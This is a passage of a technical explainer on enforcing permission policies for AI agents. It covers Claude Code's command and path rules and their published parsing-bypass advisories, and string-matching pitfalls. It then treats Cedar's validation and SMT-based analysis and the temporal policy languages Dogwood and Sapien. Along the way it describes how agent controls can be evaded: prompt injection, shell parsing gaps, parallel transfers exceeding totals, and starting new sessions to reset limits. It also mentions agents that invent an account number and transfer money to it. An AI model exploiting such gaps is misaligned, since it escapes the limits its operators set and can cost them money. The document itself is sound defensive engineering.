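Some of Claude Code's other rules also compare text but are more robust. To control which websites the agent can reach, Anthropic suggests blocking `curl` and similar programs and allowing chosen domains through a separate tool that fetches web pages. This tool receives the address as a separate argument, and Claude Code extracts the host name, ignores capitalization and removes any final full stop before comparing it with the rule. A wildcard at the end of a domain matches text only up to the next full stop, so `example.*` covers `example.org` but not a longer name that an attacker could register. Anthropic adds that an agent with shell access can still reach any address, and recommends the sandbox's network limits where the restriction must hold.

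Claude Code also checks where symbolic links lead. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a harmless name can lead to private data. An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match, while a deny rule applies if either matches. These rules cover the agent's own file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading or writing files. They don't cover a Python script that opens a file itself, which is another example of the problem with tools that accept a whole program.

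### Security advisories

Public security advisories show that command checks also fail in practice. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* lists two flaws in Claude Code from 2025, both of familiar kinds. In one, the software compared the beginnings of file paths as text when it should have compared canonical paths. In the other, the built-in allowlist of safe commands was too broad. A formal policy that permitted the same commands would have had the second flaw too, so that flaw had little to do with string matching.

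Other flaws came from the way Claude Code read shell commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) and *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) both report parsing errors that Anthropic later fixed. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24053* describes another parsing error, fixed in version 2.0.74, that weakened the limits on where the agent could write files. OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Directory Change Bypasses Write Protection* (2026) reports that Claude Code did not properly check folder changes when a command also wrote to protected folders. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 2.0.57, according to stack.watch's *Claude Code Directory Validation RCE Cve-2026-25722 Fixed 2.0.57*.

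According to most of these advisories, an attacker first needed a way to get untrusted text into the model's context. Prompt injection creates this situation, which is when an external check matters most.

The parsing errors are different from a badly written wildcard because Claude Code was already analysing the structure of commands. Its analysis differed from what the shell did, a weakness that Sassaman and colleagues criticised in intrusion detection systems. A formal policy using the same faulty parser would have produced the same wrong decisions. These cases are better evidence for giving tools separate, typed arguments than for any particular rule language.

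The advisories also count flaws without giving a failure rate, which would require the number of commands the rules checked and the number they misjudged. A flaw appears in an advisory only after someone has found and reported it and the report has been confirmed, so a product may have a long list only because it is widely used and outside researchers examine it closely. Formal policy systems for agents may have fewer reported failures because fewer people use or attack them.

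Formal systems can also fail. Cedar's security guidance warns developers against building a policy by pasting a user's input into policy text. An attacker who controls the input could end the intended condition early and turn the rest of the policy into a comment, leaving a policy that permits everyone to do everything. This is the same injection problem that the previous section described for databases. Cedar's remedy is a policy template, which has a placeholder for the value and does not let the value change the structure around it.

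### Rules that block too much

Security advisories mostly cover false allows, because a false block rarely helps an attacker. People who use an agent every day may be more familiar with false blocks. For example, a company might ban the word "delete" anywhere in a tool call to stop its agent from deleting invoices. If an employee then asks the agent to find invoices deleted last month, the rule blocks its search for the status `deleted`.

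An obvious fix is to match "delete" only as a whole word. *Tool permissions*, part of the documentation for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, recommends this for Zed's regular expressions. The notation `\b` marks the edge of a word, so `\brm\b` matches `rm`, the command that removes files, but not "storm". The same fix has an unwelcome effect in the invoice example.

| Tool call | Ban on the text `delete` | Ban on `\bdelete\b` | Ban on the tool `delete_invoice` |
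|---|---|---|---|
| `search_invoices`, status `deleted` | blocks (false block) | permits | permits |
| `search_invoices`, text `do not delete` | blocks (false block) | blocks (false block) | permits |
| `delete_invoice`, number `12345` | blocks | permits (false allow) | blocks |

Regular expressions usually count an underscore as part of a word, so `\bdelete\b` does not match `delete_invoice`. The rule now permits the action it was written to stop and still blocks a harmless search. The rule in the last column is also a string rule, but it compares the tool's name with one exact value and ignores the arguments. It works as long as no other tool can delete an invoice.

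A pattern that is too narrow can block valid input if it is used in an allowlist, or let forbidden input through if it is used in a denylist. MITRE's *CWE-186* gives the example of `[0-8]`, written by a programmer who meant to match any digit but left out 9.

In coding agents, false blocks take the form of unnecessary requests for approval. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code user can approve one particular file-deleting command by writing it out in full in a rule. If the command contains an asterisk, however, Claude Code reads the rule as a wildcard pattern and keeps asking, and no rule of this kind can prevent that. Codex had a related problem with different ways of writing the same command. *fix(core): canonicalize wrapper approvals and support heredoc prefix* (viyatb-oai and Hurd, 2026) made equivalent forms count as the same approval, such as a command that gives the shell's full path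 and one that gives only its name.

Too many of these interruptions can lead users to give up on narrow rules. *Stop asking me* (2026), a guide to running Claude Code without interruptions, describes a setup that allows every shell command except those on a denylist. The author left release commands off the denylist, so the agent could release software to customers without asking, and relied on the agent not to do so unless told to.

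## Cedar, a policy language built to be analysed

Cedar's designers left out most text operations so that software could prove what a set of policies allows. AWS developed the language for applications with many users, such as photo-sharing sites, and now also uses it for AI agents. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe its design and performance in *Cedar*. They built the language, so they have an interest in the results.

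The Cedar paper begins with an invented application called TinyTodo, where people share to-do lists. Without a policy language, the function that displays a list has to test whether the user is an administrator, the list's owner, a reader or an editor. A programmer can easily leave out a `not` or nest the conditions wrongly. With Cedar, a single call to a separate engine replaces these tests.

### How Cedar decides a request

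A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever wants to act, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The context holds other facts about the request, such as the time. When AWS uses Cedar for agents, the context also contains the tool call's arguments. If Maya, who works at the shop's refund desk, uses an agent to refund 120 dollars on order 12345, she is the principal, `issue_refund` is the action, the order is the resource, and the amount is in the context.

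Principals, actions and resources are all entities. An entity has a type and an identifier, as in `User::"maya"`, and it can have attributes, such as the price a customer paid for an order. It can also belong to other entities. Maya might belong to the refund desk, which might belong to the customer service department. Memberships form a hierarchy in which no group can contain itself, even indirectly. Cedar's `in` operator follows memberships through any number of levels.

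The shop could write its refund rule as two policies:

```
// Refund desk staff may refund less than 500 dollars,
// and no more than the customer paid.
permit (
  principal in Team::"refund_desk",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount < 500 &&
  context.amount <= resource.paid
};

// Nobody may refund an order under investigation.
forbid (
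  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.under_investigation };
```

Each policy starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The scope follows in parentheses and can limit the principal, the action and the resource. The conditions come last. A policy applies only if its `when` conditions are true and its `unless` conditions are false. The last line of the permit's condition compares two varying numbers, which the refund patterns could not do.

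To decide a request, Cedar combines each policy's scope and conditions into one true-or-false expression. It allows the request if at least one permit is true and no forbid is true, and denies it otherwise. Suppose the customer paid 300 dollars for order 12345, which nobody is investigating. Maya requests a refund of 120 dollars, then one of 400.

| Step | Refund of 120 dollars | Refund of 400 dollars |
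|---|---|---|
| `principal in Team::"refund_desk"` | true | true |
| `context.amount > 0` | true | true |
| `context.amount < 500` | true | true |
| `context.amount <= resource.paid` | true | false |
| Permit policy | applies | does not apply |
| Forbid policy | does not apply | does not apply |
| Decision | allow | deny |

Cedar denies the second request by default, because no permit applies to it. If the shop started investigating the order, Cedar would deny the first request too. The permit would still apply, but a forbid overrides every permit.

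This arrangement is useful when different people write the policies. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* describes a photo site where Jane lets her friends view an album, forgetting that it contains a private picture of a receipt. The site's own policy forbids anyone but the owner from seeing private pictures, so Jane's friends can't see the receipt whatever Jane permits. A company could limit its employees' agents in the same way.

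The order of Cedar policies doesn't affect the decision. Policies can't change data or run general loops, so evaluation always finishes, and the same request, data and policies always produce the same decision. Evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the input. In the worst case, it grows with the square of that size according to Cutler and colleagues, or with the cube according to *Cedar*, a set of slides by Torlak (2024), one of the language's designers.

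The drawback of this simplicity is that Cedar stores nothing between requests, so the application has to keep a running total of earlier refunds and supply it with each request.

### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar leaves out operators for reformatting text and regular expressions. AWS's *Limitations* notes that it also leaves out floating-point numbers, the usual way for computers to store fractions. The `<` operator accepts only whole numbers, so a shop could count refunds in cents or use Cedar's decimal type, which allows up to four digits after the point and has its own comparison functions.

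Cedar still allows string matching in two forms. The `==` operator can compare text exactly, including capitals, and the `like` operator accepts asterisks as wildcards. Cedar's operator guide gives the example `"Gotham" like "*ham"`, which is true because the asterisk can match part of a word. A policy author can therefore still write a fragile string rule. For example, a policy that permits email to any address that is `like "*example.com"` also permits email to an address at `badexample.com`.

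Cedar has dedicated types for some values that would otherwise need text patterns. For example, a policy can test whether an internet address falls within a range without matching its digits. The application still has to convert the text to the right type. Cedar can run a policy that converts a price from text to a decimal, but its policy checker rejects that policy by default because the text might not be a valid number.

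Cedar can also compare whole sets. The rule that every item on a refund must belong to the order, which was too much for the first version of the grammar in *Brain API*, takes one line:

```
resource.items.containsAll(context.items)
```

A rule that each item must have cost less than 100 dollars is harder, because Cedar can't apply a condition to each member of a set. It can't add up the members' prices either. The application would have to find the highest price or the total and pass it in as one number.

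### Checking policies against a schema

A misspelt attribute in a permit usually causes a false block, and in a forbid it can cause a false allow, because Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. Authors can catch such mistakes in advance by checking their policies against a schema. For the refund desk, it might read:

```
entity Team;
entity User in [Team];
entity Order { paid: Long, under_investigation: Bool };
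action issue_refund appliesTo {
  principal: [User],
  resource: [Order],
  context: { amount: Long }
};
```

In Cedar, `Long` is the type for whole numbers and `Bool` is the type for true or false values. Under the schema, only users can issue refunds, they issue them on orders, and every refund has an amount. Cedar's validator checks each policy against the schema and reports an error if a policy misspells the attribute as `context.amuont` or compares the amount with the text `"500"`. If the schema marks an attribute as optional, a policy must check that the attribute is present before using it.

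The validator checks a policy separately for each action and each combination of principal and resource types that the action allows. This could cause false alarms. In TinyTodo, for example, the policy for viewing a list refers to the list's readers. When the validator checks that policy for the action of creating a list, the resource is the whole application, which has no readers. Cedar avoids this problem by giving a special type to expressions that can never be true. The comparison of "create" with "view" has this type, so the validator skips the rest of the condition. The same method lets the validator warn policy writers about some policies that can never apply.

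The validator also warns about deceptive text in policies. For instance, the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" can look identical on a screen, so a reader may mistake a string that mixes the two alphabets for a different string.

Cedar's designers proved that a policy that passes validation won't produce most kinds of error, provided that each request follows the schema. Cedar's guide to validation lists the exceptions. One is arithmetic overflow, which happens when a sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit whole numbers. Suppose the shop had a broad permit for refunds and set its limit with this policy:

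```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.refunded + context.amount > resource.paid };
```

If an agent requested a refund of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 dollars, the largest number Cedar can hold, on an order with an earlier refund, the addition would overflow. Cedar would ignore the policy because of the error, and the broad permit would let the request through. A payment service would presumably reject such an amount, but the example shows why it is safer to put limits in permits. If a permit overflows, Cedar ignores it, which can only lead to a denial.

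### Turning policies into formulas

The validator checks types and doesn't compare ordinary values, so a policy whose conditions contradict each other can pass. One of AWS's examples is meant to permit refunds of up to 1,000 dollars for customers in the "Gold" or "Platinum" tier, but it uses "and" instead of "or", so it requires a customer's tier to be both. Every type is correct, but the policy can never permit anything.

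To find such mistakes, AWS's tools translate policies into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, which handles formulas over numbers, sets, strings and similar data. If *t* is the customer's tier and *a* is the amount, the faulty policy becomes:

```
t = "Gold"  and  t = "Platinum"  and  not (a > 1000)
```

The solver looks for values of *t* and *a* that make the whole formula true. There are none, because *t* can't equal two different texts at once, so the tool reports that the policy permits no requests. The solver establishes this for every possible tier and amount without testing them one by one.

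Another of AWS's examples involves two policies that are sensible on their own. A permit lets Gold customers have refunds under 100 dollars, and a forbid blocks refunds under 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers. To find out whether the permit has any effect, the tool asks whether a request can satisfy the permit without satisfying the forbid:

```
t = "Gold"  and  a < 100
  and  not ((t = "Gold" or t = "Platinum")  and  a < 500)
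```

Since *t* is "Gold", the second line can be true only if *a* is at least 500, but the first line requires *a* to be below 100. The formula can't be true, so the forbid blocks every request the permit would allow.

A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. AWS describes a shop that gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone edits the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new policy has an extra condition and looks stricter. If *q* is the quantity and *L* means that the order includes a limited edition, the two versions are:

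```
old:  q >= 50  and  not L
new:  q >= 50  and  not (L and q > 200)
```

The tool checks whether any order satisfies the new version but not the old one. Such an order must satisfy `q >= 50 and L and q <= 200`, and an order of 73 limited-edition items does. No order satisfies the old version but not the new one, so the tool reports that the new policy is more permissive. The policy's author still has to decide whether the change was intentional.

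AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced the tools' open-source release, applies the same comparison to a policy with string patterns, showing that Cedar's wildcards don't prevent analysis. The original policy lets people view their own photos, and lets anyone view a public photo whose file name is `like "*.png"` or `like "*.jpg"`. A policy writer splits it into two permits and adds a forbid for private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because the forbid also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Replacing the forbid with an `unless` condition on the second permit makes the two versions equivalent.

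All these analyses compare policies with each other or look for rules that always or never apply, but they can't compare a policy with the intention behind it. For example, a solver wouldn't catch AWS's mistake over refunds of exactly 500 dollars unless someone also wrote the correct limit in a form the solver could use.

### Sound, complete and decidable

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation into formulas would be sound, complete and decidable, and say that no earlier authorization language had such a translation. Soundness means that if the tool reports that a property holds, it holds for every possible request. Completeness means that every violation the tool reports could really happen. Decidability means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

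Much of the difficulty came from the hierarchy. Because the hierarchy has no cycles, team A can't be in team B while team B is in team A. But unless the formula includes this rule, a solver could make each team a member of the other and report a violation that can't happen. Two rules about all entities would prevent this. One says that nothing is its own ancestor, and the other says that an entity inherits the ancestors of the groups it belongs to. However, rules that begin "for all entities" make the problem undecidable, so the solver may run out of time or return no answer.

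Cedar's designers noticed that a policy without loops can refer to only a limited number of entities, which they call its footprint. The rules need to hold only for those. In the example, the footprint is A and B, and if anc(A) means the set of A's ancestors, the solver receives rules such as:

```
A is not in anc(A)
if B is in anc(A), then anc(A) contains everything in anc(B)
```

Now suppose each team is in the other. Since B is in anc(A), anc(A) contains everything in anc(B) by the second rule. That includes A, so A is its own ancestor, which the first rule excludes. By considering only these two teams, the solver correctly finds that the condition can't be true.

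This method would fail for a language with general loops, because a policy could visit any number of entities. Leaving out loops therefore makes Cedar both faster and easier to analyse.

By 2024, the designers had proved on paper that the translation was sound and complete, and were still working on a proof that a computer could check. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that they have since finished it in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The proof covers all the features of Cedar 4.4, including the step that turns the solver's answer into a concrete example request. The earlier work had no method for that step, so nobody could prove that every reported violation corresponded to a valid request. Torlak spent 505 hours on the proofs and 158 on the programs they describe, and found subtle bugs in the process.

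The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and they don't cover the separate Rust version that AWS runs in production. Developers test that version every day by giving random inputs to both versions and comparing the results. Tests of this kind had found 26 bugs in Cedar by 2024, according to Torlak's slides, and failed proof attempts had revealed another six. Random testing can't show that the two versions always agree.

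Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. In three of them, it found policies that were redundant or had no effect because another policy already covered the same requests. The developers had missed these overlaps even though they know the language well and each application has at most 15 policies.

### What the speed tests measured

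Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with two other open-source systems, Rego and OpenFGA. They wrote the rules of three applications in each language: TinyTodo and two that imitated the permissions of Google Drive and GitHub. For each size of application, they generated 200 random sets of data and made 500 requests for each set.

| Application | Cedar compared with OpenFGA | Cedar compared with Rego |
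|---|---|---|
| Google Drive example | 28.7 times faster | 60.4 times faster |
| GitHub example | 34.4 times faster | 80.8 times faster |
| TinyTodo | 35.2 times faster | 42.8 times faster |

These figures are median times, averaged over all sizes. Cutler and colleagues checked that the three systems gave the same decisions. All three applications depend on nested memberships. Cedar has a built-in operator for these and Rego doesn't, so the Rego policies had to search the groups for every request. The researchers acknowledge that Rego's times scale much better if the application works out the memberships in advance. They also say that the version of OpenFGA's data store they used is mainly for debugging and hasn't been optimised.

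The differences are also small in absolute terms. With 50 of each kind of entity in the Google Drive example, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar, 219 in OpenFGA and 676 in Rego, all less than a thousandth of a second. An agent usually waits far longer for its language model, so its user wouldn't notice which of the three languages the enforcement point used. Speed matters more to a service that makes millions of decisions.

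Analysis takes longer than an authorization decision, but developers need it only when a policy or schema changes. Cutler and colleagues split policies that covered several actions into separate policies for each action, then used the solver to check whether the split was correct. Each check took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve. They also tested a faulty case, in which the schema contained an extra action that belonged to one of the original actions. The original policy covered the extra action through the action hierarchy, but the new policies didn't. The solver found the difference, although these checks took slightly longer.

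In Torlak's later tests, the median question took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. Checking every policy in an application took seven seconds at most. Neither paper's tests show how these times grow when an organisation has thousands of policies.

### Rego, OpenFGA and Zelkova

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that many companies use to enforce rules on their servers and networks. Rego is based on Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts and rules. In *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar*, Styra argues for Rego's more flexible approach. Styra is the company behind Rego, so it too has an interest in the comparison.

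One of its examples checks each container (a package of software) in a deployment, rejects any whose address doesn't start with `hooli.com/`, and writes an error message naming it. Cedar can't go through the containers or write the message. Rego policies can also define helper rules and return answers other than yes and no, such as an instruction to redirect network traffic. The coding agents in the previous section have a third possible answer, which is to ask the user. A single Cedar decision can't return that either.

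The container rule is also a string rule inside a formal policy language. It works because the prefix it checks for ends with a slash; without the slash, it would accept `hooli.com.badguy.com/`. Rego makes such comparisons easy to write and also has regular expressions, so a Rego policy can have all the weaknesses of string matching.

Rego's flexibility makes it harder to analyse. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs give the same results, so no tool can always determine whether an edit to a Rego policy widened access, though a tool could do so for simpler policies. A team that needs loops and text functions may reasonably prefer Rego and rely on tests, but tests cover only the requests that someone thought to include.

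OpenFGA takes a narrower approach than Cedar. It is based on the design of Zanzibar, Google's internal system for permissions, and decides requests by following relationships, such as whether a user owns the folder that contains a document. This suits questions about who can see what. According to Styra, Zanzibar itself has no arithmetic, so a system limited to its design couldn't express the 500-dollar refund limit.

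The best evidence that string patterns can be analysed is Zelkova, a tool that AWS's own researchers described in 2018. It uses SMT solvers to check access policies for AWS's cloud services. Those policies often contain wildcards, for example to cover every file in a folder. Zelkova translates the policies into constraints on strings, regular expressions and binary numbers. Torlak says it runs a billion times a day.

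The case for Cedar therefore rests on its advantages over Zelkova in precision and range, not on wildcards making proof impossible. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it can report a problem that no real request would cause. It also handles a simpler language, without nested expressions, entity hierarchies or user-defined types. Torlak thinks the methods used to verify Cedar's analysis would work for Zelkova too.

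### What the application still has to get right

Because Cedar policies can't reformat text, the application has to put every value in canonical form before it requests a decision. The proofs don't cover that part of the application.

A solver could prove that the policy allows no request containing the forbidden object code from the example in Cedar's security guidance. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't cover the same code in capitals, which is a different string in the formula. The type names with extra spaces got past a check in production because of a similar gap between text and its meaning.

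Besides conversion, the application has to supply the right memberships and attributes. If Maya leaves the refund desk and nobody updates the data, Cedar will keep permitting her refunds. The application also has to send requests that follow the schema, which Cedar doesn't check by default when it makes a decision. Developers can turn on this check, which would catch an amount that arrived as text, but it doesn't confirm that every entity exists. It also can't detect an unusual spelling of an identifier, because any text is a valid string.

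This seriously limits how useful the proofs are, but allowing text functions in policies wouldn't fix it. Someone would still have to write the conversion, and each policy author would have to remember to use it. A single policy that left it out could reopen the gap. With Cedar, the application can convert a value once for all policies, so reviewers have one piece of code to check.

Some tools need more of this code than others. A refund tool needs little, because the refund amount is a number and the application can look up the order and use the database's identifier instead of the agent's text. If the shop accepts only a few currencies, the schema can list them, and the validator will reject a policy that names any other. Web addresses and file paths need much more, and most of the security then depends on code that nobody has proved correct. For a tool that takes a shell command as one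 string, a Cedar policy that uses `like` is as fragile as the patterns that Anthropic warns about.

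## Rules about sequences of actions

Cedar keeps no history of earlier actions. A policy that limits each refund to the price of the order would therefore allow three $120 refunds on a $300 order, unless the shop's own code supplied a running total. Two languages published in 2026, Dogwood and Sapien, let the policy itself refer to earlier actions.

### Why one call at a time is not enough

A shop might require a manager to approve a large refund before an agent pays it, or limit how much the agent refunds in a day. It might also stop the agent from emailing outsiders after it has read confidential records. Under such rules, the same call can be permitted or forbidden depending on what happened before it. For example, the agent may be allowed to email a supplier at nine o'clock but not at ten, because it opened the records in between.

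Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a policy that limits each refund to the original purchase price and each order to one refund. If software outside the model enforces both conditions, the shop knows the most it can lose on refunds, whatever an attacker persuades the agent to do. To enforce the one-refund condition, the software needs a record of earlier refunds.

The same gap can cause harm without an attacker. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer's account, makes up a different account number and transfers money to it. It also describes an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. Each of these calls would pass if checked on its own.

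A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, including their arguments, results and times. A temporal rule is one whose decision depends on both the current tool call and earlier calls in the trace.

### How Dogwood refers to the past

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for agents, in August 2026. Any valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood keeps Cedar's default deny and its rule that a forbid overrides every permit. Its main addition is a clause that begins with `when temporal`. Suppose the shop wants a manager to approve certain refunds. Adapted from one of AWS's examples and slightly shortened, the policy might read:

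```
permit (
  principal in Team::"refund_desk",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approve_refund"::response{
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The permit applies only if someone approved a refund of the same amount on the same order within the last hour. The approval tool has to get its answer from a manager, because otherwise the agent could satisfy the policy by approving its own refunds.

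The word `response` refers to a kind of event. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the policy engine records a request event when it authorizes a call, a response event when the tool finishes successfully, and an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. Only response events contain the tool's results, so a rule that depends on the manager's answer has to use one.

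Before each decision, Dogwood's software checks whether the temporal condition is true and stores the result in a field of the request's context. Cedar then decides as usual (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*).

The conditions use part of metric first-order temporal logic. A temporal logic has operators for the order of events, such as "at some earlier time" and "ever since". "Metric" means that these operators can have time limits. "First-order" means that a condition can use variables for data, for example to require the same order number in two events. If the present time is *t* and the time limit is *w*, the two basic operators work like this:

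- `formerly within w P` is true if an event that satisfies P happened between *t* − *w* and *t*.
- `A since within w B` is true if an event that satisfies B happened between *t* − *w* and *t*, and A has been true at every event after it, including the present one.

The refund policy above has a weakness, because `formerly` stays true for the whole hour. The agent could use one approval for several refunds of the same amount. AWS's pattern for a single-use approval replaces `formerly` with `since`:

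```
!Action::"issue_refund"::response
  since within 1h
Action::"approve_refund"::response
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true if an approval happened within the last hour and the agent has completed no refund since then. The table shows the results of applying both versions to a trace in which every call concerns an 800-dollar refund on the same order.

| Time | Tool call | Rule with `formerly` | Rule with `since` |
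|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `issue_refund` | blocks | blocks |
| 10:05 | `approve_refund`, and the manager agrees | | |
| 10:06 | `issue_refund` | permits | permits |
| 10:10 | `issue_refund` | permits (false allow) | blocks |
| 11:30 | `issue_refund` | blocks | blocks |

Dogwood has four ready-made operators for common rules. InfoQ describes them as macros, which are abbreviations for longer expressions in the underlying logic.

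| Operator | What it works out | Possible rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | whether something happened | a manager approved this refund in the last hour |
| `count_within` | how many times it happened | the agent issues at most ten refunds an hour |
| `count_distinct_within` | how many different values appeared | refunds go to at most five customers an hour |
| `sum_within` | the total of a value | refunds come to less than 2,000 dollars in 24 hours |

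An example from AWS shows what a sum looks like without the abbreviation. It is the condition of a forbid, again slightly shortened:

```
exists (total: Long).
  (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint). where
    (formerly within 5m
      (Action::"transfer_funds"::request{ input.amount: amt }
       && tp(t))))
  == total && total >= 3000
```

The expression adds up the amounts of all transfer requests from the last five minutes and stores the sum as `total`. The forbid rule applies if the total is 3,000 or more. The variable `t` records when each request happened. Without it, the sum would count two transfers of 1,000 dollars only once, because they have the same value of `amt`. The total includes the present request, so an agent can complete two transfers of 1,000 dollars, but the policy blocks the third.

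### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several tool calls at the same time, which can make a rule about totals fail. In an AWS example that InfoQ recounts, a policy limits transfers to a total of 5,000 dollars, and an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars each before any of them has finished.

| Transfer requested | Total of completed responses | Decision using responses | Total of requests | Decision using requests |
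|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | allow | 2,000 | allow |
| Second | 0 | allow | 4,000 | allow |
| Third | 0 | allow | 6,000 | block |

A policy that sums responses allows all three transfers, so 6,000 dollars leave the account. Changing one word so that the policy sums requests makes it count the transfers still under way and block the third. A test that makes one transfer at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake if the policy that sums responses also adds the current amount, because it would then block the third transfer too.

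Counting requests can cause false blocks. If the bank rejects a transfer that the policy permitted, the request stays in the trace and counts toward the limit until the time window passes.

The single-use approval has the same weakness as the faulty total, because it also depends on responses. An agent that requests two refunds at once could get permission for both before either is complete. AgentCore, the AWS product that enforces Dogwood policies, makes only one authorization decision at a time in each session, but this doesn't seem to solve the problem, since a refund can still be under way when the next decision begins.

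Some rules have to check for completed actions instead of requests. AWS gives the example of a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If the rule checked for requests, the current request would match it, and the agent could never make a transfer. The rule therefore has to check for a completed transfer, so it won't stop two transfers that start together.

### What counts as history

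In AgentCore, a temporal rule applies to one session, which is a group of calls with the same session ID. The application decides when a session begins and ends, and the caller sends the ID with each request. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller can therefore reset a limit by starting a new session. If an attacker controls the software that chooses the ID, a spending limit offers little protection.

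A new session contains no earlier approval, so a rule that requires one before a refund will block the refund. But it also contains no earlier transfers, so a spending limit starts again from zero. A rule against emailing outsiders after reading confidential records would also stop applying, even if the agent had kept notes from the earlier session.

If Maya uses three sessions in a day, each has its own total, so the shop still needs a database to add them into a daily total for the whole shop. AgentCore can look back 24 hours at most, and Dogwood can't yet express a limit that resets at midnight. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add time windows that start and end at set clock times.

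The rule about confidential records fits Dogwood better if all the work happens in one session. A shortened version might read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { !(context.input.recipient like "*@ourshop.com") }
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"read_customer_file"::request
};
```

The policy uses `request` because the engine records a response shortly after the tool finishes, so an agent that received the file and emailed it immediately might act before the response was in the trace. The policy also blocks harmless emails, such as a note to a supplier about a late delivery, because it checks only whether the agent read a file, not what the email contains. Systems that track where each piece of data came from can apply a narrower rule.

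### What Dogwood gives up

Temporal policies are easy to get wrong, and several of the policies in AWS's tutorial about an imaginary private bank don't match their descriptions. One is meant to stop an agent from trading if no human adviser has interacted with it for 15 minutes. As printed, it does the opposite, permitting trades unless an adviser has interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes. Another is meant to limit the total value of trades, but it adds up a value from requests for market prices. A third is meant to ensure that the agent trades only in the client's portfolios, but it compares the client's profile number and never checks the portfolio.

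The tutorial also has a problem with how its policies combine. It writes most of its limits on trades as separate permits, and Dogwood, like Cedar, allows a request if any permit applies and no forbid does. If the bank installed all of the policies, an agent that had just looked up a price could make a 30,000-dollar trade without the approval that another policy requires for large trades, because the permit about recent prices would be enough to allow it. The bank could avoid this by writing each limit as a forbid, as AWS does for the spending limit in its documentation.

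Cedar's analysis tools help policy writers find policies that allow more than they intended, but the tools don't support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for this reason. Part of Cedar's method relies on each policy referring to a limited number of entities, but the total of an agent's transfers can depend on any number of earlier events.

Some analysis might still be possible, because Cedar receives the result of a temporal condition as a field in the request, and an analyzer could treat that field as an unknown true-or-false value. It could then report that a large trade is possible when "recent price" is true and "approved" is false, which would reveal the problem with the bank's permits. It couldn't detect a condition that adds up the wrong tool's requests, because that mistake is inside the temporal condition.

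Dogwood also depends on a trustworthy event log. The operator needs reliable clocks and a way to confirm that each event is genuine. Tool and field names have to stay the same, or a rule will miss earlier events. The log has to survive a crash, and one customer's history must never affect decisions for another customer. The log also creates a privacy risk because the arguments and results of tool calls often contain private data, so the operator has to decide how long to keep them.

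Evaluation can take longer as the log grows. AgentCore limits this slowdown by allowing at most three temporal operators in a policy and deleting events after 24 hours. Along with Dogwood, AWS released a program meant for exploring and testing the language, not for production. However, AWS has since announced a separate engine that developers can run themselves.

Dogwood's rules can prevent an action but can't require one. For example, a policy can stop a refund that nobody approved, but it can't ensure that the agent eventually pays an approved refund. Logicians call such requirements liveness properties, and AWS plans to support them in the language.

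### Regular expressions made of tool calls

*Sapien*, which Google researchers published in October 2026, describes a policy engine based on regular expressions. These expressions work much like the patterns that failed to enforce the refund limit, except that they match sequences of tool calls instead of characters.

| Meaning | With characters | With tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | `ab` | `read_inbox . send_email` |
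| Either one | `[ab]` | `read_inbox + read_calendar` |
| Any number of times | `a*` | `search_web*` |

Under the policy in the first row, the agent can't send an email until it has read the inbox. Sapien permits a call only if the trace so far plus the new call could be the beginning of a permitted sequence.

Sapien also has an operator called shuffle for tasks that an agent can carry out side by side:

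```
(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)
```

The agent can switch between the two tasks at any point, but it must read the inbox before sending the email and search the web before posting the message. Without shuffle, the policy writer would have to list every possible order. Two tasks of two steps each have 6 possible orders, and three such tasks have 90.

Order alone can't enforce the refund limit, so a Sapien policy can also save the result of a call and use it in a later condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund a broken item on order 12345. In Sapien's notation, the policy might read:

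```
look_up_order(order_id="12345")@order .
issue_refund(order_id="12345", amount=PREDICATE(within_price))

def within_price(amount):
    return 0 < amount <= order.result["paid"]
```

The notation `@order` saves the call and its result under the name `order`. The condition `within_price` is a small Python function that compares the proposed refund with the price the customer paid. If the agent requests a refund before looking up the order, Sapien blocks it. After the lookup, if the order cost 300 dollars, Sapien blocks a refund of 400 dollars and permits one of 120. It blocks any refund after that because the permitted sequence is complete.

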